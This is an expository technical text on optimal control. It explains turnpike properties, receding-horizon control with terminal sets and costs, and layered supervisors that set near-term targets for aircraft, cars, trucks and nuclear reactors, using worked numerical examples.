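The controller must also be able to reach the steady point with a total penalty that does not grow with the length of the run. This is a form of controllability, which concerns the states a controller can steer a system to. If the run has a required final state, the controller must also be able to reach it from the steady point.

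Adding up the inequality over a whole run shows that the run's cost is at least the cost of steady operation, plus all the losses, minus a constant. A run that goes to the steady point and stays there has a cost of at most the steady amount plus another constant. The best run's cost can be no higher, so its losses cannot add up to more than a fixed total, however long it lasts. For example, when the altitude hold has no terminal cost and the aircraft starts 1,000 feet from its setpoint, the best run has a cost of at most 162. Each step spent more than 100 feet from the setpoint adds more than 1 to the cost, so the best run can have at most 161 such steps, even in a run of a million, though it actually has only three.

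*On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems* (2015) also proves converse results, which derive dissipativity from the existence of a turnpike. *Strict Dissipativity and turnpike for LQ Optimal Control Problems* (2023) gives conditions that still apply when the best steady point is at the limit of the constraints, as it might be for a power plant running at full output.

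Sometimes a turnpike exists only because of constraints. In Grüne's system with the doubling state, the stage cost, u², penalizes only control effort. If the state must stay between −2 and 2, the best policy is to keep it near zero, where small corrections are enough. Without those limits, the best policy is to do nothing and let the state grow without bound.

### Where the far end does matter

In the altitude example, the requirement to land has less effect on actions further from the end because the stage costs favour a particular height. Suppose instead that x is the distance still to fly and the stage cost is only u². With a terminal weight of q = 100, the gains counting back from the end are 0.990, 0.498, 0.332, 0.249 and 0.200, while with q = 0 they are all zero. Five steps from the end, the controller still moves only because of the terminal weight.

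Trélat and Zuazua describe a similar case, a runner in a 1,500-metre race whose best speed is nearly constant except at the start and finish, while their position keeps changing. They call this a partial turnpike. An airliner's height and speed can settle in the same way, but its destination affects its heading from the beginning. It is therefore useful to give an autopilot the next airport, but not the airfield where the aircraft will be parked for good in 25 years, because thousands of flights to other places come first.

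A pure final-state goal has no stage costs. If the only requirement is to finish at x = 0 and nothing limits u, any action now is optimal as long as one more step remains to make up for it.

Stocks that run down are a more serious exception. In Faulwasser and Grüne's main example, a fishery, the fish regrow. The highest sustainable density is 5, and the best steady density is 2.75. Whether the density starts at 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5, the best plan brings it to 2.75 and holds it there, then fishes at the maximum rate near the end because leftover fish have no value in the objective.

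Suppose a remote generator has 100 tonnes of fuel and no resupply, and each extra tonne burned in a day is worth less than the one before. The best plan is to burn the same amount every day, which is 10 tonnes if the fuel has to last ten days and 5 tonnes if it has to last twenty. If 20 tonnes must remain at the end, the amounts fall to 8 and 4. Both the end date and the final state directly affect how much the operator should burn today. There is no turnpike, because the only way to hold the fuel level steady is to switch the generator off.

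A component's decommissioning date can affect how the operator should use it now. A battery that lasts 3,000 charges can provide 300 a year for ten years or 600 a year for five. Knowing only that the battery will eventually wear out does not help the operator choose between those rates.

Faulwasser and Grüne note that a turnpike exists only if the controller can get close to the steady point from every starting state under consideration. Irreversible choices can break this controllability condition. In Rhoden's retirement model, for example, a closed plant cannot reopen, so carbon prices years ahead matter to today's decision.

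There can also be more than one turnpike. Trélat and Zuazua give an example with two equally good steady states, at about 0.059 and 1.961. The best run goes to one or the other depending on where it starts and where it must finish, so the final state can determine the first action even on a long run. However, they had to set a parameter to ten decimal places to make the two equally good. If one were slightly better to hold, its advantage would add up, and on a long enough run it would outweigh any difference in getting there and leaving.

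In another of their examples, the best behaviour is a cycle rather than a steady state. Over 100 units of time, the quantity being minimised totals about 45.7 for the cycle and about 52.4 for the best run that stays near the steady point. A short stretch of the cycle would therefore work as a near-term target for this system, but a fixed setpoint would be the wrong choice.

### Replanning without changing the objective

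Someone who favors long-term objectives could accept all of this about prediction error and still argue that replanning is enough. The pilot with the faulty compass spent the whole flight aiming at an airfield 1,000 km from the starting point and still arrived within 0.17 km of it, because new measurements corrected the errors along the way.

Grüne's analysis shows that a controller can plan only a short way ahead and still perform well on an objective that has no end. The total cost over an infinite run is usually too hard to optimise directly, so the analysis approximates the problem with receding-horizon control. If the system is strictly dissipative and some further technical conditions hold, the average cost per step exceeds the best steady cost by at most an error that shrinks as the planning horizon grows. With suitable requirements on where each plan ends, the average equals the best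 steady cost.

Errors in distant predictions may do little harm. Faulwasser and Grüne report that for several classes of problem, a disturbance's effect on the best plan decays exponentially with distance in time from the disturbance. They simulate the heating of a rectangular area over 10 units of time, with a controller that carries out only the first 0.5 units of each plan before replanning. Calculating the later part of the plan much more coarsely barely affects the part that the controller uses.

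The argument from relevance therefore supports short planning more than short objectives. Where the turnpike conditions hold, a near-term target sacrifices little performance, but that doesn't show that a long objective does any harm. On the 200-minute flight, once the aircraft has reached cruising height, a controller that only holds 10,000 feet behaves almost exactly like one that is planning the landing. Forty minutes before the end, the best path is still only about 200 feet below the setpoint. Soon afterwards the paths separate, and somebody has to give the altitude hold a new target.

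## Receding-horizon control and the danger of looking too short a way ahead

According to Gammelli and colleagues, receding-horizon control developed in the chemical industry in the 1970s. The method let engineers include hard limits, such as maximum temperatures, in each plan. Chemical processes also change slowly, so the computers of the time could finish one plan before the next was due. Robots now replan tens or hundreds of times a second.

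Where the turnpike property holds, short plans lose little performance. But a plan can satisfy every constraint until it ends and still leave the system in a state from which it cannot continue safely. Engineers prevent this by restricting the states in which each plan may end. They can also add a penalty that depends on the final state, which can make even a very short plan account for the distant future.

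### The algorithm

The controller repeats one cycle for as long as it runs:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model to predict the next n states for different sequences of n inputs.
3. Among the sequences that satisfy the constraints, find the one with the lowest cost.
4. Apply the first input of that sequence and discard the rest.
5. One time step later, start again.

Written out, the problem in steps 2 and 3 is to choose u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ to minimise

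c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + g(xₙ)

subject to

- x₀ = the measured state
- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) for every step of the plan
- xₖ in X and uₖ in U for every step of the plan
- xₙ in T

Here n is the number of steps in the plan, not in the whole run. X contains the allowed states and U the allowed inputs. The terminal set T contains the states in which a plan may end. The model f leaves out the disturbance w because future gusts are unknown at planning time. The controller corrects for them at the next measurement.

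Suppose the altitude hold from the earlier examples plans three steps ahead with no terminal cost, and the aircraft is 1,000 feet below its setpoint. By the earlier table of gains, the best plan is to climb 600 feet, then 200, then not at all. The controller carries out the first climb, but a gust leaves the aircraft 500 feet below the setpoint instead of 400. The new plan is to climb 300 feet, then 100, then not at all. The controller never reaches the step where it would stop climbing, because by then it has a newer plan.

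### A car that brakes too late

Gammelli and colleagues warn that a car with a short planning horizon may brake too late for an obstacle. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s toward a wall 50 m away and can brake at up to 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop from speed v, which is 40 m at 20 m/s, so it has 10 m to spare.

Its controller plans one second ahead and replans every second. The controller must avoid the wall, and its objective function penalizes any departure from 20 m/s, so it slows down only if a constraint forces it to.

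| Time | Distance to the wall | Distance needed to stop | Does a one-second plan exist that misses the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 40 m | Yes |
| 1 s | 30 m | 40 m | Yes |
| 2 s | 10 m | 40 m | No |

At the start, the car can hold 20 m/s for a second without violating any constraint, which takes it to 30 m from the wall. A crash is unavoidable from there, but the controller still finds an acceptable plan, because another second at 20 m/s ends 10 m short of the wall. Every plan fails only once the car reaches that point, at two seconds. If the car brakes fully then, it hits the wall at about 17 m/s. Braking fully a second earlier would have reduced the impact speed to 10 m/s.

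Now add one requirement, that each plan must end in a state from which the car can still stop. If the car brakes at a constant rate a for one second, its speed falls to 20 − a and it covers 20 − a/2 metres. That leaves 30 + a/2 metres to the wall, so the requirement is

(20 − a)² / 10 ≤ 30 + a/2

Multiplying by 10 and collecting terms gives

a² − 45a + 100 ≤ 0

The smaller root is (45 − √1625)/2, or about 2.34, and the larger one is far beyond what the brakes can do. The controller must therefore brake at 2.34 m/s² or more in the first second. At exactly that rate, it ends the second at 17.66 m/s with 31.17 m left, which is just enough distance to stop under full braking.

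Planning five seconds ahead would also have worked for a car at 20 m/s. Four seconds would remain after the first step, enough for the car to stop, and avoiding the wall would by itself require the same 2.34 m/s². But at 40 m/s the controller would have to plan nine seconds ahead, whereas with the extra requirement one second is enough at any speed.

### Ending every plan somewhere safe

The states from which the car can stop form its terminal set T. If v is the speed and d the distance to the wall, T contains every state in which v² ≤ 10d. What makes this set useful is that the car can always stay in it. After a second of full braking, the speed is v − 5 and the distance is d − v + 2.5. Ten times that distance is 10d − 10v + 25, which is at least v² − 10v + 25, or (v − 5)². The new state is therefore in T as well. (If v is below 5, the car simply stops within the second.)

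A set is control invariant if every state in it satisfies the constraints and, for each state x, some allowed input κ(x) keeps the next state in the set. For the car, κ is full braking.

A control-invariant terminal set gives the controller recursive feasibility, which means that if it can find a valid plan now, it will be able to find one at every later step. The proof constructs the next plan from the current one. Suppose the current plan is

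u₀, u₁, u₂, …, uₙ₋₁

and ends at xₙ, which is in T. The controller applies u₀ and arrives at x₁. It can now drop u₀ from the front of the plan and add a safe move at the back:

u₁, u₂, …, uₙ₋₁, κ(xₙ)

The old inputs take the system through states x₂ to xₙ, which the controller has already checked. The added move keeps the system in T. The shifted plan therefore satisfies every constraint. The controller may well find a better plan, but it always has at least this one, and the same argument applies at the next step. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025), which works through the proof for mobile robots, divides the new plan the same way, into a part that overlaps the old plan and a part that needs the terminal set.

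The choice of terminal set also affects how far ahead the controller must plan. If T contained only states in which the car is stationary, a one-second plan would exist only at speeds up to 5 m/s, because the car cannot lose more speed than that in a second. Two-second plans would work up to 10 m/s and four-second plans up to 20 m/s. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) gives the general rule that, with a control-invariant terminal set, any state that allows a short plan also allows a longer one. A designer can therefore make up for a small terminal set with longer plans, but these take more computation. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) recommends a large set for this reason. If T is the largest control-invariant set, plans of any length exist from every state that some controller could keep safe for ever. The car's actual set is the largest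 one, so a one-second plan exists from every state in which the car can be kept safe.

The guarantee depends on the model being accurate, because the proof assumes that the system reaches x₁. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². After the first second of gentle braking, the car needs 39 m to stop but has only 31 m, so it hits the wall at about 8 m/s. If the designer had assumed 4 m/s² from the start, the calculated stopping distance would have been exactly 50 m, and the controller would have braked fully at once.

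New information can also break the guarantee. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on robots in unknown surroundings, notes that the terminal set may change from one plan to the next, and that the proof then needs a condition linking each set to the one before. If a new sensor reading puts the wall 5 m closer, the last plan's final state may no longer be in the set.

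### What the end of a plan is worth

Like the invariants discussed earlier, a terminal set keeps the system within its constraints but doesn't make it progress toward its goal. With no terminal cost, the altitude hold does nothing when only one step remains. If it always plans just one step ahead, that is always the case, so an aircraft that is 1,000 feet too low stays there indefinitely without violating any constraint.

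The remedy is a terminal cost that represents everything after the end of the plan. Let V(x) be the lowest cost that any controller could achieve over the whole remaining run from state x. Bellman's principle is that the rest of an optimal run must itself be optimal, so

V(x) = minimum over u of [ c(x, u) + V(f(x, u)) ]

The right-hand side is exactly the problem that a controller planning one step ahead solves when its terminal cost g is V. Substituting the whole right-hand side for V gives the two-step problem, and repeating the substitution gives longer ones. All of these problems have the same best first input, so with this terminal cost, a controller that plans one step ahead acts exactly like one that plans over an infinite horizon.

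For the altitude hold, V(x) is about 1.618x², and a one-step plan with 1.618 as its terminal weight has a gain of 0.618, the same as in the endless run. The table shows how far the total penalty over an endless run exceeds the minimum when the designer gets the weight wrong.

| Terminal weight q | One-step plans | Two-step plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never reaches the setpoint | 3.0% more |
| 1 | 3.0% more | 0.06% more |
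| 1.618 | No extra cost | No extra cost |
| 100 | 22% more | 0.4% more |

A weight of 1 is 38% too low, yet the one-step controller that uses it has a cost only 3% above the lowest possible. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a result by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. Planning ahead with an approximate terminal cost is equivalent to solving Bellman's equation with one step of Newton's method, a fast way of solving equations by successive correction. The resulting behaviour is usually better than the approximation it started from.

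A short planning horizon therefore doesn't imply a short objective horizon. The heating controller described earlier plans two hours ahead, but it would heat its tank at 2 a.m. if its terminal cost credited hot water with the money it will save at 6 p.m. Someone would have to look at the terminal cost, or at how the designer arrived at it, to tell whether the controller was optimizing for two hours of comfort or fifteen years of it. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2021) similarly describes a planner with a limited horizon as short-sighted until a value function supplies the missing information about the rest of the problem.

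If the objective discounts later costs, the equivalence holds only when the terminal cost uses the same discount factor. V must also account for constraints that apply after the plan ends, for example by giving an infinite cost to any state with no safe continuation. This makes a separate terminal set unnecessary. In practice, engineers can rarely calculate such a function.

### Trucks that look 0.4 seconds ahead

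Hamze and colleagues could not use a terminal set because their controller drives a heavy truck on a simulated three-lane highway, where other vehicles can pull in front at any time and no set of states is certain to stay safe. Instead, they penalized small gaps and collisions and used a terminal cost learned by a neural network in the same simulator. Each step of a plan covers 0.4 seconds, and each version of the controller made 100 simulated drives.

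| Terminal cost | Steps planned | Drives with a collision | Cost per step | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 86% | 234,519 | 2.5 ms |
| None | 2 | 0% | 1,769 | 4.3 ms |
| None | 5 | 0% | 754 | 17.5 ms |
| Learned | 1 | 0% | 1,475 | 29.1 ms |
| Learned | 3 | 0% | 329 | 91.6 ms |
| Learned | 5 | 1% | 1,872 | 176.0 ms |

The first row shows the same problem as the car and the wall. With one-step plans and no terminal cost, the truck kept its speed as it came up behind slower vehicles. The controller could rate a lane change as better than braking even when the next lane also had a slow vehicle. Adding the learned terminal cost removed all the collisions without lengthening the plan. Planning one more step also removed them, so the 86% is better evidence of the danger of looking too short a way ahead than of the need for a learned cost.

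The evidence for the learned cost is stronger at three steps, where the truck's cost was less than half of 754, the best result without it. But results varied so much between drives that this gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. The truck also drove more slowly, at 21.1 m/s compared with 22.6. Hamze and colleagues conclude that the learned cost gives better driving with shorter horizons and less computation, but by their own measurements each decision took about five times as long to compute.

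The cost fell as plans lengthened from one step to three and then rose again, and at five steps one drive ended in a collision. The number of steps would have made no difference if the learned cost and the traffic predictions had been exact. These results fit a warning in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a terminal cost only penalizes a bad final state and cannot rule it out.

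Hamze and colleagues also tried a cruder terminal cost, which they computed by simulating a fixed driving rule for some steps beyond the end of the plan. With ten extra steps, collisions for one-step plans fell only to 39% of drives. With twenty, they rose to 43%, and they also became more common for every longer plan. The longer simulation made the driving worse because it kept the other vehicles in their lanes, so its forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they went.

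No single horizon length is safe for every situation. *An Optimal Solution to Infinite Horizon Nonholonomic and Discounted Nonlinear Control Problems* (2024) tested several lengths on a simulated car-like vehicle from two starting points. 20-step plans led to a higher cost than necessary from both, while 40-step plans reached the lowest possible cost from only one.

### Short plans for logical goals

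Receding-horizon planning also works for yes-or-no requirements, such as "keep visiting this place and never hit anything". *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes one such method, developed by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, which splits a route into short stretches because the full problem is so large. On a road network of 282 cells, the vehicle may be in any cell and each cell may or may not contain an obstacle, which makes 282 × 2²⁸² combinations, or about 10⁸⁷. A controller computed in one go would need a response to all of them.

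The designer first sorts the states into regions W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, ordered by distance from the goal, with only goal states in W₀. A map F then gives each region a target region that is closer to the goal. The designer also writes an invariant, Φ. For each region Wᵢ, the controller has to satisfy a short-horizon specification:

If the system starts in Wᵢ with Φ true, and the environment behaves as assumed, then Φ stays true, the system obeys every safety rule, and it eventually reaches F(Wᵢ).

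The survey illustrates this with ten states, ν₁ to ν₁₀, in five regions. The system starts at ν₁, in W₄, and the goal is ν₁₀. The controller always plans a path to the region two steps closer to the goal, except in W₁, where it plans a path to the goal itself. At the start, it therefore works out only how to get from ν₁ to W₂. As soon as the system enters W₃, at ν₅ or ν₆, the controller drops that plan and works out how to get to W₁. From W₂ it plans for W₀. The controller follows each plan only until the system enters the next region.

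If every short problem has a solution, the system keeps moving to regions closer to the goal, and because there are finitely many regions, it must reach the goal. The invariant Φ keeps the short problems solvable. Suppose one state in W₂ led only to a forbidden state. A plan from W₄ that ended in that state would reach its target but leave the next problem with no solution, just as the car's first one-second plan did. The designer writes Φ to exclude such states, so it serves the same purpose as a terminal set. The ordering of the regions corresponds to the terminal cost, since only the ordering gives a short plan the direction of the distant goal.

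In the road example, the vehicle must repeatedly visit two marked cells without hitting an obstacle. It must stay in the right-hand lane unless an obstacle blocks that lane, and enter an intersection only when the intersection is clear. The invariant requires roughly that obstacles never surround the vehicle, and that it leaves its lane only when an obstacle is in that lane. With targets two regions away, each short problem has at most 4,608 states (9 × 2⁹, for nine cells). A 2 GHz laptop solved each one in about 1.5 seconds.

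A program called a goal generator can choose the intermediate targets once someone supplies the invariant. It links one region to another if the short problem of getting from the first to the second has a solution, then searches the links for a route to the goal. The controller is given only near-term targets, but they are chosen to lead to the distant goal. Finding a good invariant and ordering still takes knowledge of the particular problem, and researchers have only partly automated it.

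### Planners that supply targets to other planners

Short plans with terminal sets also create a practical need for near-term targets. Suppose a robot moves at most 1 metre a second, plans five seconds ahead, and must end each plan within half a metre of its target. If its target is 100 m away, no valid plan exists. *Integrating Planning and Predictive Control Using the Path Feasibility Governor* (2025) deals with this by adding a component between the path planner and the controller. The component selects a point on the planned path for which the controller is certain to have a valid plan. In the example, that could be a point 5 m away, and the point would move along the path as the robot does.

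The upper layer can also cause trouble by setting a target that the machine cannot reach. A planner with a simplified model of a car may produce a line through a corner that the tyres cannot hold. *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) avoids this by giving the planner and the tracking controller the same vehicle model. The designers can then tune the planner for smoothness and the controller for close tracking, because the car should be able to drive every line the planner produces.

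In some designs, the layers' objectives cover very different lengths of time. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) concerns systems that must reach a target area while avoiding unsafe ones, despite random disturbances. The upper layer uses dynamic programming to produce a rule for the whole run, working backwards from the end as in the altitude calculation. The lower layer is a predictive controller that tracks the reference signals this rule generates. It needs no information about the target area, and its terminal set guarantees that it always has a valid plan.

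An upper layer can change more than the target. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart room whose lower layer adjusts devices such as the air conditioner to balance comfort, brightness and cost. The upper layer monitors conditions and changes the lower layer's objective and constraints in response. In extreme weather, for example, it can give comfort a higher priority. But the standard form of predictive control that the paper starts from has no terminal set, so it does not guarantee that a valid plan will exist after the constraints change.

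Niepötter, Grimm and Cunis (2025), in *Novel Multi-objective Switched Model Predictive Control with Feasibility and Stability Guarantees*, work out how to guarantee feasibility and stability when a supervisor switches between several controllers, such as one tuned for economy and one for performance. All the controllers plan at every step, but the supervisor sends only one controller's input to the machine. If it sends the economy controller's input, the machine does not go where the performance controller had predicted. The performance controller then cannot reuse its old plan with a safe move added, so the usual proof fails for it, and it may have no valid plan when the supervisor switches to it.

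One solution is to require every plan, after its first step, to satisfy the limits and terminal sets of all the other controllers. The supervisor can then switch at any moment and the new controller will have a valid plan, although each controller has fewer plans to choose from. The guarantee requires compatible terminal sets and no disturbances. A second version allows for disturbances, but only in machines that settle on their own without control.

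Even if a valid plan is always available, a supervisor that keeps switching back and forth between controllers could prevent the machine from ever settling. Niepötter and colleagues therefore also restrict the supervisor, allowing it to return to a controller only if that controller's predicted cost has fallen since it was last in charge.

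## How aircraft and power plants get their targets, and where an end state belongs

On an airliner, the pilots and the flight management system share the job of supervisor. The flight management system is a computer that holds the planned route and sends the autopilot a target speed, altitude and track for each part of it. The pilots can override any of these targets by dialling in a different value, often because air traffic control has given them a new instruction.

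### One flight, phase by phase

The table follows a typical long flight, though the details vary with the aircraft and the airport.

| Phase | Current target | What starts the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | The end of the assigned taxi route, at low speed | Clearance to take off |
| Take-off | The runway centreline, then the speed for the initial climb | Passing a set height, often 1,000 to 1,500 feet above the runway |
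| Climb | A climbing speed, and the highest altitude that air traffic control has allowed so far | Coming close to the cruising altitude |
| Cruise | A steady altitude and speed, and the track to the next point on the route | Reaching the calculated start of the descent, with clearance to descend |
| Descent | A descent path and a speed | Picking up the radio signals that mark the approach to the runway |
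| Landing | The runway centreline, a slope of about 3 degrees and an approach speed, then a gentle touchdown | Slowing to taxiing speed |

The flight ends at a gate, and the next one begins with another taxi. No target refers to the airfield where the airline will eventually retire the aircraft. The day's destination begins to affect the altitude target at the top of the descent, a point the flight management system calculates backwards from the runway. On a 3-degree slope, an aircraft needs about 110 nautical miles to lose 35,000 feet, so it should start descending roughly that far from the runway.

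Some limits apply in every phase. The airframe can bear only a limited load, and the aircraft must keep clear of obstacles and other traffic. In the air, it must also fly faster than its stall speed, below which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and slower than its maximum speed. Both speed limits still apply when the crew extends the flaps for landing, but their values fall. The available controls also change between phases. Beggs and Tucker (2018), in *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour*, point out that wheel brakes are of little use in the air, so their model pairs each state with the controls available in it.

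*Achieving Fully-Automated Aircraft Flight with Limited Resources* (Atkins and Durfee, 1996) describes a program that flew a simulated F-16 fighter from take-off, around a circuit of the airfield and back to a full stop on the runway. The program's planner had the full stop as its final goal and a list of intermediate goals leading to it. The low-level controller received only a commanded altitude and heading, and worked out how to move the controls to achieve them.

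### The modes of a reactor

A reactor can stay in one mode of operation for months, so its operators need targets they can hold for as long as the mode lasts and drop when it ends. *Mode-Target Games* (Balkan, Vardi and Tabuada, 2015) gives a general form for such requirements. In one of its examples, adaptive cruise control, the car holds the driver's chosen speed on an open road and a time gap when it is behind a slower car. If the slower car turns off, the controller drops the time gap and returns to the chosen speed.

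For each mode M with target T, the requirement is

eventually always M ⟹ eventually always T

The formula requires that if the system settles in mode M for good, it also settles in T for good. A controller could meet this requirement and still ignore any mode that is going to end. Balkan and colleagues argue that a controller cannot know in advance whether the mode will end, so it has to start moving toward the target. But the formula has no deadline, so the controller could wait an hour before starting. A system that switches between modes forever also meets the requirement, even if it never reaches a target.

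Balkan and colleagues apply this form to a pressurised water reactor, the most common kind in Western countries. In hot shutdown, the chain reaction has stopped but the water is still hot and under pressure. In cold shutdown, the water has cooled below its normal boiling point. For the chemical targets in the table, Balkan and colleagues simplified figures from EdF, the French electricity company.

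| Mode | Target | What usually starts the next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Less than 0.1 mg of sodium per kg of water | The reactor is ready to drive the turbine |
| Power operation | The electrical output that the grid requests | A planned outage or a fault |
| Hot shutdown | Between 15 and 50 cm³ of hydrogen per kg of water | A return to start-up, or work that needs a cold reactor |
| Cold shutdown | More than 1 mg of oxygen per kg of water, or more than 50 cm³ of hydrogen if the operators choose not to add oxygen | The end of the work |

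The specification leaves out power operation, where engineers understand the chemistry better than during start-up and shutdown. It covers only the water chemistry, while operators also have to control temperature, pressure and the chain reaction.

In all four operating modes, the fundamental safety function of a nuclear plant's equipment is to remove heat from the core at the proper rate, according to *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies* (Cetiner and Ramuhalli, 2019). A plant has several routes for this heat, but only the one through the turbine produces electricity. Heat removal is therefore an invariant, while electrical output is a target that changes with demand.

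Moving a plant from one mode to another takes long procedures and a lot of labour. For a small experimental reactor, Cetiner and Ramuhalli propose automating these changes with a finite state machine, which is a list of modes and the conditions for moving between them. It would sit between a bottom layer of ordinary feedback loops and a top layer reserved for planners that search through possible courses of action. Cetiner and Ramuhalli had not yet designed the top layer, and they considered such planners a risk to the project's schedule because industry had rarely used them.

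### Choosing the setpoints

Real-time optimisation finds the best value for each target, which a list of modes does not determine. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (Papasavvas, 2021) compares its role in a factory to that of a baker. The bakery's owner decides every few months or years what quality and quantity of bread to produce. The baker turns this decision into a temperature and a baking time. The oven's regulator measures the temperature almost continuously and adjusts the power.

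Let u be the setpoints and y the measurements once the plant has settled. The optimiser looks for the u that minimises an operating cost

φ(u, y), subject to g(u, y) ≤ 0

where g contains limits such as safety rules and product quality. The difficulty is that the optimiser has only an imperfect model of how y depends on u, so it corrects the model with measurements. Suppose the model puts the cheapest baking temperature at 200 °C, but trials around 200 °C show that the cost is still falling as the oven gets hotter. The optimiser can adjust the slope of its cost curve to match, which gives a higher best temperature, and then repeat the process there.

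These trials take place on the real plant, so a bad step can break one of its limits. Papasavvas shows that one popular method has a significant risk of breaking limits, and proposes a change that reduces this risk. He also reports that no existing method could yet fully automate the choice of setpoints.

The engineer in his account wants to maximise profit over the plant's whole life, but the controllers receive only the next setpoints. As in the turnpike examples, finding the best steady operating point does not require knowing when the plant will close. But equipment wears out, and steady-state optimisation accounts for wear only indirectly, through limits intended to extend the plant's life.

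### A reactor supervisor with a long horizon

*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with wear. It simulates a 280-megawatt reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt, with two pumps that gradually deteriorate. Changing the reactor's power wears the pumps faster than running it steadily, so following the grid's demand closely this week can bring forward a repair shutdown that is still months away.

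| Layer | What it decides | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Power targets for each hour of the coming month, and whether to service the pumps | Monthly |
| Reference governor | Whether the next power target would break a limit, and what to use instead | Hourly |
| Feedback loops | Control rod position and the power of each pump | Continuously |

The supervisor is a program trained by reinforcement learning, which means it improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward. Lim and colleagues base it on the receding-horizon principle, so it works out a policy over months or years, applies it for a week or a month, and then updates it with new information. In their demonstrations they ran it once a month. A detailed simulation of the reactor would have been too slow for training, so they trained a neural network to stand in for the simulation. The network can reproduce 60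 months of operation in about one second.

Each pump has a health score of 1 − K/3.125, where K measures how much performance it has lost. The supervisor must keep both scores above 0.2. The reference governor uses a fast model of the reactor to check each power target against a minimum flow through each pump and a maximum temperature of 890 kelvin (617 °C) at one outlet of the heat exchanger. If the model predicts a violation, the governor changes the target. Below the governor, one feedback loop moves the control rods, changing power by no more than 5% of full power per minute. Two others adjust the pumps to keep the coolant at 550 °C entering the core and 650 °C leaving it.

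The longest demonstration lasted a year according to most of the paper and four months according to its conclusion. It began on a simulated 1 January with two worn pumps, each with a health score of about 0.63. After a month, the supervisor shut the plant down to service both pumps, and the plant restarted on 1 March. In March and April, the governor sometimes kept the plant from reaching the supervisor's power target. Hourly measurements helped correct the fast model's estimate of the core's power, which stayed within 1% of the detailed simulation.

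The governor did not always keep the temperature below its limit. As with the car on the wet road, it can enforce a limit only as reliably as its model predicts what will happen. The fast model is least accurate while the power is changing, and in one test it slightly underestimated the temperature, so the governor approved a target that broke the limit. In another test, a steam generator fault sent hotter coolant back to the heat exchanger. The temperature passed the limit immediately, because the governor had no warning of the fault, and again later, because the model underestimated the fault's effects. Lim and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin to the limits.

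No reactor of this exact design exists, so the researchers used a more detailed simulation in place of a real plant. They didn't compare their supervisor with one that looks only a month ahead. The study therefore shows that a supervisor can pursue a long-term objective through short-term targets, but not how much the long-term objective improves the results.

### Landing, docking and dismantling

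For some tasks, the end state is the whole point. A landing controller that holds a perfect slope but never touches down has failed. Engineers often write such tasks as reach-avoid requirements, which Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, express as

(◇[0,T] Target) ∧ (□[0,T] Safe)

The first half requires the system to reach the target before time T. The second requires it to stay safe until T, even after it arrives. Beggs and Tucker use a similar definition without a deadline, in which the system must stay out of an "avoidance zone" until it reaches the end zone. Both definitions constrain the path as well as the destination.

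So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study a harder task, in which the system must reach a region and then stay there while avoiding hazards. In their most complex test, a simulated F-16 with 17 state variables must settle in a target region near the ground while flying very low through a narrow corridor.

A common approach is to give each route a score, where lower is better, and add a penalty for entering a hazard, but then the designer has to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose a direct route scores 10 before any penalty but goes 2 metres into a hazard, while a short detour scores 15 and clears the hazard by 1 metre. If the penalty is less than 2.5 per metre, the direct route has the lower total.

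So and Fan avoid this choice by using the epigraph form of the problem. It introduces a cost limit z and scores each route by the larger of two numbers: how far the route goes into a hazard, and how far its cost exceeds z. A route is acceptable only if its score is zero or less. The table adds a longer detour, which has a cost of 20 and clears the hazard by 3 metres.

| Route | Score if z = 12 | Score if z = 15 |
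|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 2 |
| Short detour | 3 | 0 |
| Long detour | 8 | 5 |

No route is acceptable with a budget of 12, but the short detour is acceptable with a budget of 15. The direct route is unacceptable however large the budget is. The method searches for the smallest budget that works and, for each budget, uses reinforcement learning to find a control rule with the lowest score.

MIT News' *A step toward safe and reliable autopilots for flying* reports that the method matched or exceeded the safety of existing ones and was ten times better at reaching the goal region and staying in it. These results come from simulations, and the researchers still planned to test the method on hardware. The task has a fixed destination, but So and Fan's objective covers an infinite run, so a jet that flies through the target region and out the other side has not succeeded. Once the jet arrives,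 the destination becomes a maintenance goal, meaning the jet has to stay in the region.

Landing a rocket is a stronger case for an end state. Suppose a rocket is 1,000 metres above its landing pad, falling at 100 m/s, and must touch down at zero speed in 20 seconds. The plan that uses the least control effort (the square of the engine's acceleration, summed over time) slows the rocket by 5 m/s² throughout. If the pad is 100 metres lower, the best plan starts at 3.5 m/s² and increases steadily to 6.5 m/s². Moving the end state by a tenth of the distance therefore changes the first action by 30%. In the earlier flight example, with 100 minutes to go, the requirement to land barely affected the next action.

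Even a rocket landing needs a path constraint as well as a final state, because the optimal path to the pad may pass through the ground. *Optimal Powered Descent Guidance with Pyramid-Shaped Approach-Angle Constraints* (Frenkel and Shaferman, 2026) fixes the rocket's final position and velocity but also keeps it inside an upside-down pyramid with its tip at the landing point. If the rocket reaches a side of the pyramid, the controller cancels the part of gravity that would pull it through, and the rocket descends along that side.

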